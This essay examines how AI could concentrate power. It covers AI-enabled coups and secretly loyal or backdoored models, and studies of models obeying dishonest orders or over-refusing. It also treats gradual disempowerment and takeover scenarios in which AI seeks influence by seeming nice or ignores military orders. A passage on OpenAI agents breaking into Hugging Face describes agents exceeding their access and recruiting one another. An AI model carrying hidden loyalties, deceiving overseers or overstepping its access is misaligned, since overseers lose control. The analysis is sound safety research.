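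In practice, people seldom decide independently whether to refuse. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which describes a military coup as a contest over expectations. Most soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so each decides by guessing what the others will do. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have already won, or they gather the generals, declare that everybody present supports the coup, and count on nobody objecting. A tenth of an army can succeed this way if the rest stay passive, even if most of them dislike the new leader.

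The calculation changes if people's willingness to refuse rises and falls together. Suppose that half the time everyone is fearful and each person refuses with probability 0.1%, and half the time everyone is defiant and each refuses with probability 3.9%. The average is still 2%, but the plan now goes through 46% of the time with 100 people and 83% of the time with ten. Replacing 90 of the 100 people still helps the leader a great deal, but less than before, because people who tend to be afraid at the same time were a weaker check to begin with.

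A single refusal may not stop a plan, since the leader can often dismiss whoever refuses and ask somebody else. But people can still withhold their cooperation after a coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that faced such widespread discontent that it handed power back to a more democratic one. A regime with capable enough AI might keep the country running without the cooperation of discontented people.

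The calculation also assumes that AI agents never refuse. Ninety copies of one model would tend to decide alike, so the chance of stopping the plan depends mostly on how often that model refuses. Ninety people who each refuse independently with probability 2% would stop the plan 84% of the time. The model would have to refuse 84% of the time to be an equally strong check.

### Do AI subordinates refuse less?

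In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people and AI models the same dishonest instructions. In one task, a participant reported ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six every time earned the most. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for someone else to report the rolls. They gave these instructions to 975 other people, who had a financial incentive to follow them, and to four models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a second task, the agents declared income subject to a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross.

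When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, the human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of the time. The models obeyed about 95% of the time in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. The gap remained when each group received the instructions written for the other, so the wording doesn't explain it.

Warnings reduced the models' cheating, but in the die-roll task, three of the four models still usually cheated unless the researchers ended the user's instructions with an explicit ban on false reports. A user who wants to cheat would leave that ban out.

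Delegation also made dishonest requests easier to give. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves. When they could instead set a machine's dial anywhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. The bicycle company's owner might tell an orchestrator to "maximise sales" without having to ask anyone to lie about the brakes.

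The experiment's stakes were small, and its models are now old. The human agents also could not talk to one another, so it tested individual conscience rather than the shared expectations that matter in a coup.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 newer models on requests for help with gaining or removing power. The models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user would gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5% of those in which somebody else would lose power without the user gaining any, and 23.6% of those in which the user would take power from somebody else. In this last group, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% when the victim was an individual to 41.3% when it was a society.

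The models do refuse to help with large power grabs more often than small ones, but 41% is only about half of the 84% in the calculation above. A user can also choose a lenient model, since average refusal rates across all the power-related requests ranged from 1.0% to 35.1% between models. These figures are only a rough guide to how AI soldiers or officials would behave, because the models had their reasoning switched off and were giving advice rather than carrying out orders.

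An AI's refusals don't always protect people from those in charge. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) tested whether models would help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, often after discussing why the rule might not deserve obedience. AI officials with this habit would be more likely to enforce a usurper's decrees than to help anyone evade them.

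Rank may also affect whether agents comply with harmful requests. Sub-agents constantly take requests from those ranked above them, and *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that agents complied with more harmful requests when they were given a lower status than the requester.

The evidence suggests that AI subordinates refuse plainly dishonest orders less often than people do. But how often they refuse depends heavily on the developer, which can train them to refuse power grabs. This gives the developer some influence over what every customer's AI subordinates will agree to do.

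### Could a small group use AI to seize a country?

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, very few of them in established democracies. Forethought describes three ways AI could make coups easier. All three assume AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as planning, hacking and weapons design. Two also require governments or armed forces to have deployed such systems.

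**A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that put the leader's orders above the law.** In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a foreign threat hurries to buy robot soldiers. The developer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when they conflict.

The weakest step is persuading an institution to accept such systems, because this would happen in public view. Generals, judges and legislators would have good reason to object, and Forethought agrees that AI systems won't be slavishly loyal by default. But it argues that leaders already have a legitimate claim to obedience, and that few people would scrutinise the details during a war. In the interview, Davidson suggests that loyalty from 10% of the army's AI systems could be enough if the other 90% are built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.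 A cautious-sounding rule such as "when in doubt, don't act" would then help whoever moved first.

**Secret loyalties.** The head of an AI company could have its AI researchers train the next model to serve that person secretly. That model would help train its successor the same way, until secretly loyal systems were running weapons. Researchers have already built models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it. But Forethought says these deceptions are basic and easy to discover, and that putting one into a major company's model would now take too many people to stay secret.

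The weakest step in the plot is keeping the secret through every new model and inspection. If each generation carries a 20% risk of discovery, the secret has a 41% chance of surviving four generations. If the risk is 5%, that chance rises to 81%. The risk would be closer to 5% if inspectors had weaker AI than the company or couldn't see its training data. The plot also requires the company to have replaced most of the researchers who might notice it, leaving few people inside who could refuse to take part.

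A few executives or officials could gain power by keeping exclusive access to the best AI. They might use it to hack an army's robots, secretly build weapons in automated factories, or get better political advice than any opponent. Forethought expects fewer people to have access over time because training costs are rising, AI that improves itself could extend the leading developer's advantage, and governments may merge the leading projects into one.

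The weakest step here is turning superior thinking into control of people and things. Factories need materials, land and electricity, which are hard to hide, and a brilliant political strategist can still lose an election. Forethought itself is unsure how much better than people AI will be at strategy. Hacking is the most direct way to turn knowledge into force, but only if the army already depends on robots and many of them share the same weaknesses.

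The three mechanisms can reinforce one another. In Forethought's longest scenario, the head of a government AI project replaces its researchers with obedient AI, follows an AI adviser's suggestion to plant secret loyalties, and eventually surrounds the White House with robots. Each added step makes that exact scenario less likely, but a real plotter could use whichever mechanisms were available.

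Of the three, loyalty to a head of state seems to need the fewest new developments. Heads of state already have a recognised right to give orders, and some have removed the checks on their power without AI. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which went from a fairly healthy democracy to an authoritarian state. An executive at an AI company would first have to gain control of armed force.

### What happens if capital replaces labour?

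People can also gain power legally, by owning whatever does the work. Economists call productive property, such as machines, buildings and software, capital. A country's income is divided between labour, as wages, and the owners of capital, as profits, interest and rent. How the division changes as capital accumulates depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace workers with capital when wages rise relative to the cost of capital. In a standard economic model,

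capital income / labour income = A × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour, and A is a constant. The table shows what happens if labour starts with 60% of income and capital per worker grows tenfold.

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Labour's share of income afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 32% |
| Infinite (machines can do everything workers do) | 13% |

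Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, believe that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, has been below 1 until now. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital doesn't easily replace labour in the United States. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so extra hammers are worth less and the worker's labour is worth more. This has limited the inequality that comes from accumulating capital. Robots that can use the hammers would remove this limit by raising σ above 1, and almost all income would eventually go to the owners of capital.

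Ownership is already very unequal. Trammell and Patel put the United States' Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). About 42% of Americans own no shares. Many people's main asset is a house, which isn't used to make robots. Many AI start-ups are private, so ordinary savers can't easily invest in them.

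In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo also expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. AI eventually takes over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Their wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. If €3 of computing could do an hour of somebody's work, that hour would end up paying about €3.

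This could take away workers' bargaining power even if they keep their jobs. Restrepo argues, according to Fortune's (2026) summary, that much human work isn't important enough to be worth automating. A strike by people who do such work would inconvenience their customers but wouldn't slow the economy. The bicycle company might keep a receptionist because visitors like being greeted by a person, but the receptionist couldn't stop production by striking.

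The economist Brian Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026) that capital's share of income can rise without approaching 100%, and could settle at 60% or 70%. For labour's share to fall to zero, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people at everything, or capital must grow without limit. Capital grows without limit only if it always earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward people for saving. Shortages of land or energy could prevent that. So could technological progress, because an AI chip loses value quickly when a much better one comes out every year.

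This is a strong objection to the claim that labour's share will reach zero, but a weaker one to the claim that power will shift, because workers whose share fell from 60% to 30% would still lose a lot of economic influence. A more basic uncertainty is whether σ will rise above 1 at all. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that if people still have to do some essential thinking, AI's effect on inequality is limited and mostly temporary.

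Recent income figures are not enough to tell whether AI is shifting income from workers to owners of capital. From the end of the Second World War until 2001, American workers received between 60% and 65% of the country's income. By the spring of 2026 they received 52.8%, the smallest share on record, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Most of that fall came before companies used much AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) notes a long-standing objection that much of the measured rise in capital's share comes from housing and from firms charging higher prices, rather than from machines.

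Wages can rise while workers' share of output falls. In the model from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), 10% more AI capital raises wages by about 0.35% and output by 1.38%, so labour's share falls by about 1%. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) predicts falling wages for people whom AI can replace, and wages that grow faster than the economy for those who both help to build AI and work well alongside it.

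Income gives people power when they use it to hire others. Hadshar argues in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that turning money into power this way is slow today, because employers must find willing people with the right skills, and very large organisations are hard to run. With AI, an owner could buy more computing power and run another million AI workers. Governments might also come to depend on taxes from AI companies rather than from citizens. Some oil-rich states already get most of their revenue without taxing their citizens, and tend to be less accountable to them.

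### Who stands to gain?

The sociologist Michael Mann identifies four sources of social power: ideological, economic, military and political. Ideological power comes from shaping what people believe and value, and political power comes from running a state. The sources can support one another, but having one doesn't guarantee the others. A rich company, for example, may have no soldiers. The table compares five groups that could gain from directing AI subordinates.

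| Group | Main sources of power | What AI subordinates could add | Who could still stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Economic, ideological | Large workforces, and influence over what customers' agents will do | Governments, chip suppliers, rivals and remaining staff |
| Owners of chips and data centres | Economic | Income from every agent, and the ability to cut users off | Governments, and customers with another supplier |
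| Governments | Political | Enough staff to use powers they already have on paper | Courts, legislatures, voters and armed forces |
| Armed forces | Military | Force that needs fewer soldiers' consent | Whoever pays for, programs or can disable the machines |
| Individuals with many agents | Economic, some ideological | The output of a small company | The supplier of the agents |

AI companies have an unusual kind of ideological power. Hadshar expects the world to change so fast that journalists and judges will need AI to decide what deserves their attention. In one of her scenarios, elections continue, but biased AI systems help political parties choose candidates the technology companies like. Voters could switch to other systems, but only if they had a reliable way to detect the bias.

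Companies that own chips and data centres can charge for every agent that runs on them, and some AI companies own data centres too. But a data centre can't be moved abroad, so the local government has more power over its owner than over a software company.

Governments often have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. If a city has ten inspectors for 20,000 restaurants, most minor violations go unnoticed. With 20,000 AI inspectors, the mayor could, without changing any law, enforce every rule against all restaurants, or only against those whose owners support the opposition. Human inspectors might have refused to target the opposition, or told a newspaper about it.

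Armed forces may gain less power than they seem to. Robots could let a general act without soldiers' consent, but the general would then depend on the company that maintains the software. A head of state who controlled that software could also bypass the general.

The owner of the bicycle company also gains power, mostly power-to. With twenty agents, the company can study markets that only a large manufacturer could once afford to study. But the owner commands the agents only as long as the supplier provides them on acceptable terms, and competitors can hire the same agents.

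### What could spread power instead?

If AI concentrated power in very few hands, nearly everyone would lose, including most politicians, most rich people and the staff of every AI company except the winner. Together they should be able to stop it, which Hadshar regards as the strongest objection to her own view. She replies that they may not notice in time, since companies can keep their capabilities and deals secret, and that rising share prices could win over people who would otherwise resist. Both replies are plausible but depend on how quickly power shifts, since politicians who would miss a change that took six months might well respond to one that took ten years.

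**Competition among AI companies** makes exclusive access harder to get. Martorell and colleagues could choose models from seven American and nine Chinese developers, though not all of these are close to the frontier. If several companies have similar systems, each can inspect the others' models for hidden loyalties, and an army can buy from more than one. Customers get capable systems at lower prices and gain some bargaining power because they can switch companies. But each company still controls its own systems. Competition also makes a model's refusal less effective, because the user can then try another model.

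**Open-weight models** are models whose weights anybody can download and run. They spread command over AI agents to more people, because the developer can't alter or withdraw a copy that runs on somebody else's computer. The bicycle company could keep its agents even if the developer went bankrupt or raised its prices. Running their own copy also lets users remove the model's tendency to refuse. The weights are free but the computers aren't, so only people with many chips can run very large workforces.

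**Cheap access** to agents lets small users do more but usually adds little to their power relative to large users. Suppose an agent costs €10 a day. An owner with €200 a day can run 20 agents, and a corporation with €2 million a day can run 200,000. If the price falls to €1, they can run 200 and 2 million, so the corporation still has 10,000 times as many. Small users gain on large ones only in jobs where extra agents soon stop helping. For example, a local newspaper may need only fifty agents to read every contract the city has signed, and the mayor gains nothing from having a thousand read the same contracts. Cheap agents could therefore strengthen some checks on power without making resources more equal.

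**Slow adoption** preserves the current command structure, though it doesn't spread command or capability to more people. As long as most firms and ministries rely on human staff, those staff can still refuse orders. Only about a quarter of US businesses use AI at all, so this protection remains strong in most of the economy. It is weakest inside the AI companies, where agents already do much of the work and where a secret loyalty would start. Military rivalry could also lead armed forces to automate long before restaurants or town halls do.

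**State pressure on AI companies** can stop an executive from keeping the best systems private, but it may move control of them from the company to the government. Forethought wants governments to oversee AI companies more closely, but warns against merging the leading projects into one, which would leave nobody outside it with AI good enough to inspect it. If a law required the leading company to give its most capable model to the government, and only the president's office received it, the president could gain the exclusive access that the law was meant to prevent. Giving the model to the legislature, the courts and independent auditors at the same time would let each use it to check what the others were doing.

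## Could power pass from people to AI systems?

Suppose the president's office, the legislature and the courts all have the leading AI model. People still hold every office and sign every decision. But if they sign whatever the model recommends because they have no time to check its recommendations, the model is largely deciding, although nobody gave it the right to.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The paper is about companies, where people could have formal authority without much real authority long before AI. Shareholders have limited control over the board, and top executives often approve their divisions' projects without much scrutiny.

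### How can a subordinate decide without the right to?

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate look for a project to carry out. The candidates look alike at first, and some would do so much harm that nobody would pick one at random. The superior finds out what each project would bring with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. A superior who knows picks the best project for the superior. If only the subordinate knows, the subordinate proposes its own favourite and the superior accepts it, since the alternative is to do nothing. The subordinate therefore effectively decides in

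(1 − E) × e

of cases. Suppose the owner of the bicycle company understands 5% of purchasing decisions well enough to judge them, and the orchestrator understands 95%. The orchestrator then decides in 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of cases. The owner decides in 5%, and in the remaining 5% or so nobody knows enough to act. The owner has the right to overrule the orchestrator every time.

E falls as the superior supervises more subordinates. In this model, if the subordinates work as hard as before, the superior's total attention stays the same, so each subordinate gets a smaller share. The table assumes that the owner has enough attention to understand one agent's proposals completely, and that each agent understands 95% of its own decisions.

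| Agents under the owner | Chance that the owner understands a proposal (E) | Share of decisions the agents effectively make |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 47.5% |
| 20 | 5% | 90.3% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 94.5% |

An owner who goes from two agents to twenty loses nearly all real authority, and adding another 180 makes little difference.

Aghion and Tirole found that a company can benefit from overloading its managers, because subordinates who expect to get their way try harder to find good projects. This matters less for AI agents, which a developer can train to search thoroughly whether or not anyone will overrule them. But urgency, another factor in the model, could matter more. A superior who has to decide quickly investigates less. If competitors' agents change their prices every hour, an owner who needs a day to approve a price will probably approve prices in advance.

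The model also shows what happens when the orchestrator's aims match the owner's. Let α be the share of the best possible profit that the owner can expect from the orchestrator's favourite project. Before the cost of checking, the owner can expect

E + (1 − E) × e × α

of the best possible profit. With E at 5% and e at 95%, that is 95% if α is 1 and 23% if α is 0.2. Without the orchestrator it would be 5%, so the owner gains from using even a badly matched one.

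Matching the orchestrator's aims to the owner's doesn't return any real authority to the owner, because α, which measures that match, doesn't appear in the formula for who decides. A closer match tends to move more authority to the orchestrator. Understanding a decision raises the owner's expected profit by 1 − αe, as a share of the best possible profit. That is 81% when α is 0.2 but only 5% when α is 1, so an owner who trusts the orchestrator has less reason to check. If the trust is mistaken, the owner stops checking when it would be most valuable.

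All this assumes that the orchestrator's preferred project does the owner at least some good. If the project could do serious harm, the owner would be better off rejecting proposals that nobody has time to understand.

### Losing influence without a seizure of power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that whole societies could lose control in a similar way, without any AI system trying to seize it. People steer the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. But all three also serve people because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. It is easy to overlook how much this dependence matters because no economy or state has ever functioned without people.

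Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because they want to earn money, and customers can pay for it mainly because they do useful work themselves. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. If AI took over most paid work, companies would instead produce for whoever had the money.

Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers would eventually have no one left to spread it. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas among themselves would remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm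 and needed people to make it famous, but it has survived partly because models reproduce it easily.

States needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which helped bring about mass education and wider political rights. AI could supply the revenue, administration and policing instead. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what existing law says. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, voters and politicians would keep formal authority, but the probability that they knew enough to choose for themselves would fall towards zero.

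Power could pass from people to AI systems without anyone planning it. A company that requires human approval is slower than rivals that don't, and a government may fear falling behind other countries. Attempts to protect people in one area can weaken them in another. If the state paid everyone an income from taxes on AI, people could still buy things, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed their work.

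Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. If the economy grows twentyfold while people's share of spending falls from 100% to 10%, people can buy twice as much as before but determine only a tenth of what the economy produces. This is relative disempowerment, which rising living standards could hide. Disempowerment becomes absolute if AI-run companies outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. This step is the least certain part of the argument because the price of necessities would have to rise faster than people's incomes, and governments would have to let that happen.

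### Would people let it happen?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. These scenarios do need AI that can eventually replace people at nearly everything. If progress stopped permanently while people still did an essential tenth of the work, those people would keep a good deal of bargaining power. But a temporary halt would only delay the process.

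A more obvious objection is that people would notice power shifting to AI systems and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that whoever resists will lose to competitors who don't. This is more convincing for companies than for countries. A company that keeps an expensive human staff may go bankrupt within a year, while a rich country can put up with slower growth for decades, unless a rival turns its faster growth into military strength. Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but regard such limits as stopgaps that depend on international coordination.

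People might also keep their influence by owning AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues argue against this by citing the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that owners can lose power to other people, but it doesn't show that humans as a whole would lose control.

Pensioners are a better counterexample to the theory. Most of them do little paid work, yet democratic governments take care of them, partly because they vote. So explicit control, such as voting, can work for people whose labour the state doesn't need. But pensioners live among younger people who work, pay taxes and expect to grow old, and no country has relied on votes alone.

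In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) reject the assumption that AI must develop towards replacing people. They want more research on systems that make teams of people and AI more capable. Whether this would prevent disempowerment depends on whether such teams can compete with AI working alone. In advanced chess, such teams eventually couldn't, but companies need people for work that chess doesn't involve, such as finding out what customers want.

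### Slow loss and sudden breakdown

Paul Christiano, who expects AI's capabilities to grow gradually, described two ways in which people could lose control in *What failure looks like* (2019).

Power could pass to AI systems slowly, starting with goals that are easy to measure. If I want Bob to vote for Alice, I can test thousands of messages and keep the ones that work, but I can't use trial and error to find out whether he *should* vote for her. AI makes measurable goals much easier to pursue. Police could reduce reported crime by discouraging complaints, and financial advisers could persuade investors that their money was changing the world when it wasn't. The bicycle company's orchestrator could raise customer satisfaction scores by leaving customers with failed brakes out of its surveys. At first people would spot such tricks and fix the measures. Later the fixes would become too complicated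 for people to design, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, by contrast, every AI system could do exactly what its user wanted and people could still lose influence.

Power could pass to AI systems suddenly if some of them seek influence. Scoring well in training would help such systems gain it, because developers deploy the systems that score well. Testing whether systems seem nice may then reward those best at seeming nice. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. If it did produce them, they would behave well until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might then disrupt a few systems, putting others in situations unlike their training and causing them to fail too.

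Suppose a country has ten essential automated services and can cope unless five or more fail on the same day. If each fails on 1% of days, independently of the others, five or more will fail together on about one day in 41 million. If a shared flaw instead makes all ten fail on the same 1% of days, the country will be unable to cope on about one day in 100. Someone who checked each service separately would find the same 1% failure rate in both cases.

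Christiano also imagined a bloodless version in which military leaders give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it. The leaders would still have formal authority, but they might have lost real control long before they tested it. There might be few warnings, because people who are good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them act.

Christiano still thought people would most likely avoid catastrophe. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman, who writes on AI risk, objected that the slow stage would not last. If people still had fairly trustworthy AI, they would use it to build better AI and reverse much of the damage, and if they could no longer reverse it, they would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano agreed that the essay was misleading about how long the slow stage would last, and suggested that an outright takeover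 might happen about a year after things went wrong.

Shulman's objection also applies to gradual disempowerment, which needs a long period in which people have lost much of their influence but not all of it. The objection is strongest if the people who want to reverse the damage can act alone. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, Christiano said they might not be able to, because once people have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI workers, almost everyone doing that work would oppose a reversal and could prevent it. There might also be little time for a slow stage. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), by November 2026 Christiano was warning on a podcast that AI able to do all remote work, or even overthrow governments, might arrive within a year.

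### Does AI's gain have to be people's loss?

Bales examines whether people would lose power if AI systems gained it, a step that many arguments about AI takeover skip. Illegitimate power-over requires a victim, so if AI systems have it over people, people have lost power. But one party can gain power-to without another losing it. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to by becoming rich, and the patients gain it too. The usual argument is that AI systems will seek power because money and technology help with almost any goal. This argument is about power-to, so it doesn't directly show that people would lose power.

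According to Bales, AI systems might still use their power-to to get power over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from switching the systems off. This would require the systems to be in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are capable enough to control people, but people still have something to offer them or can still threaten them. Even in that zone, trade could be a better strategy than force, because people would fight back with help from the AI systems they still controlled.

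AI systems might also take resources that people need, even without aiming to control anyone. How much they would take depends on their goals. An agent with one minute to judge a single share purchase needs very little, while an agent whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, can always use more.

People could also lose their say over where civilisation is going, which Bales calls disenfranchisement. This needn't make their lives worse. In Bales's example, people keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Bales considers the case for the more radical kinds of disempowerment speculative because it relies on strong assumptions about how capable and ambitious AI systems will be.

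These doubts weaken the argument for a sudden takeover more than the argument for gradual disempowerment. Bales assumes a scenario in which AI systems seize power, and mostly sets aside what happens when many systems with modest goals interact. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario consists of such interactions. Even if every orchestrator in the economy had only a modest goal, such as producing a good market report, people might still have less and less say over what companies produce.

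### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known opposing case. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they expect AI to change a great deal.

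*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique by the blogger oliviahelens, responds to the view that AI's effects will come slowly, because inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them each take time. As the critique summarises this view, people and organisations will stay in control, and more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI. Oliviahelens thinks the view is probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but objects that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

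Aghion and Tirole's model also suggests that a person whose job is to control AI has real authority only over the decisions they understand. If that share, E, is 5%, they mostly approve decisions they don't understand. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast therefore depends on keeping E high, perhaps by giving each person fewer decisions to check or by requiring agents to explain their decisions better.

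In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In July 2026, Narayanan defended the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?*, but only "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that recursively improves itself. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In August, Narayanan and Kapoor presented early evidence from two case studies that agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research.

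In the ordinary economy, the events of 2026 fit their view well. Most American businesses still don't use AI, and Luna's shop lost money.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is harder to classify. Brian Jackson, an analyst, told Fortune (2026) that the models were trying to complete a task that people had assigned, and that OpenAI could still shut them down. A University of Sydney article blames a gross failure of security governance at OpenAI rather than an emerging superintelligence. OpenAI did keep the power to stop its agents, and it is responsible for what they did. But unlike ordinary software, whose security holes do nothing until somebody exploits them, the agents looked for holes themselves and recruited one another to help, so keeping control of them takes more than the usual precautions.

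The exception for self-improving AI also makes the theory hard to test, because slow adoption supports the theory, while very fast progress inside an AI company could fall under the exception. The theory is most useful for forecasting how AI spreads through ordinary businesses, and less useful for AI companies, where the use of agents has risen much faster.

### How could we recognise real authority in an AI?

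People relied on experts long before they relied on AI. A patient can't check a surgeon's decisions during an operation, so the surgeon has real authority over those decisions. But the patient could have asked for a second opinion beforehand, other surgeons can review the operation afterward, and a court can award damages. Real authority becomes a threat to human control when people can't detect a bad decision or can't take it back.

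How often people approve an AI's proposals is a poor measure of how much authority they have over it. Two owners might each approve 98 proposals out of 100, one after understanding them all and the other after reading none. An auditor could tell them apart by adding 20 proposals with serious faults. An owner who rejects 18 of these has real authority over such decisions, while one who rejects only 1 has very little. Counting how often people overrule the AI is less reliable because, as Aghion and Tirole point out, subordinates don't propose what they expect the boss to reject. An AI that never needs correcting may have learned what the owner wants, in which case the owner is still largely in charge.

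The orchestrator's errors can also help show who has authority. A calculator's mistakes don't favour anyone, but if the orchestrator keeps buying more of its supplier's services than the company needs, its decisions serve somebody's aims, probably the supplier's. The supplier could settle this by trying to change the behaviour. If it succeeds, the real authority belongs to the supplier, which is a company run by people. An ordinary bug can be hard to remove, but it doesn't adapt to get round corrections. If the behaviour returns in a new form after every correction, and the orchestrator hides it, the AI system itself is more likely to have the authority.

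Control also depends on how much it would cost to take decision-making back from an AI system. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who can stop a project only at a high cost, and who therefore stops it only when letting it continue would cost even more. If replacing the orchestrator would cost €200,000, the owner will tolerate bad decisions that cost less than that. Ordinary software can also be expensive to replace, so a high replacement cost is a sign of AI authority only if the software makes choices that nobody in the company understands.

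Aghion and Tirole also suggest finding out whom people try to win over. If dealers stop taking the owner to lunch and start writing their offers for the orchestrator, they evidently believe the orchestrator decides.

For whole societies, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation. Unsupervised spending is the most promising measure because companies could calculate it from their payment records. Legislative complexity is weak evidence on its own, since few people could understand tax laws long before legislatures had AI.

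## What keeps people in command of a chain of agents?

An owner who has time to understand only 5% of an orchestrator's decisions can still limit in advance which decisions it may make. These limits hold even when nobody is watching, provided that software enforces them, so that they don't depend on the agents remembering them.

### How can people limit what they delegate?

The simplest arrangement is to let an agent do whatever its user is allowed to do. If the owner of the bicycle company gives the orchestrator the password to the company's bank account, the bank can't tell which of them made a payment. *Overlaying Governance* starts instead from the principle that every agent has its own identity and only the authority a person has delegated to it, directly or through other agents.

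The owner can then pass on part of that authority, for example letting the orchestrator read the supplier contracts but not the payroll. Limiting which files and accounts an agent can reach is usually easier than listing every permitted action, because agents come up with actions that nobody thought to list. The owner can also add conditions, such as an expiry time of noon on Friday. In this framework, an agent can access a file only if an unbroken chain of delegation leads back to a person who may open that file, and the system checks the chain at each request. The orchestrator and all its sub-agents therefore lose access at noon on Friday.

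A depth limit, K, sets how many levels of sub-agents there can be below the orchestrator. If K is 0, the orchestrator has to do everything itself. If K is 1, it can create sub-agents, but they can't create any of their own. If every agent that may delegate creates ten sub-agents, the total number of agents is

1 + 10 + … + 10^K = (10^(K+1) − 1)/9

The table also shows the chance that an instruction from the orchestrator reaches the lowest level intact, assuming each handover preserves it 95% of the time.

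| Depth limit, K | Agents in all | Instruction reaches the lowest level intact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 11 | 95% |
| 2 | 111 | 90% |
| 3 | 1,111 | 86% |

With a depth limit of three, 1,000 of the 1,111 agents are on the lowest level, and on average about 143 of those work from a garbled instruction. A mistake by one of the ten agents just below the orchestrator can mislead the 110 agents beneath that agent. A depth limit alone doesn't keep the group small, because an orchestrator with a limit of one could create a thousand sub-agents. The owner also needs to limit the number of agents or the budget.

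Another option is to require approval from several principals, such as any two out of three. Suppose the owner, the accountant and the workshop manager each approve 10% of bad payments and 90% of good ones. If they decide independently and two of them must agree, only 2.8% of bad payments and 97.2% of good ones go through. The benefit disappears if the accountant signs whatever the owner has signed, or if all three ask the same AI model what to do.

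### Can an agent pass on more authority than it has?

No agent should hold more authority than the one that delegated to it. If the orchestrator can't read the payroll, no agent below it should be able to do so on its behalf. Otherwise an agent could escape any limit by creating a sub-agent without that limit.

Applying the rule to each agent separately doesn't limit how much the agents can spend together. If the orchestrator may spend €1,000 and allows each of its ten sub-agents to spend €1,000, none of them has more authority than the orchestrator, but together they could spend €10,000. If all 1,111 agents in the three-level chain had the same allowance, they could spend more than €1.1 million. An agent therefore has to divide its budget among its sub-agents, although it can give all of them its permission to read a file.

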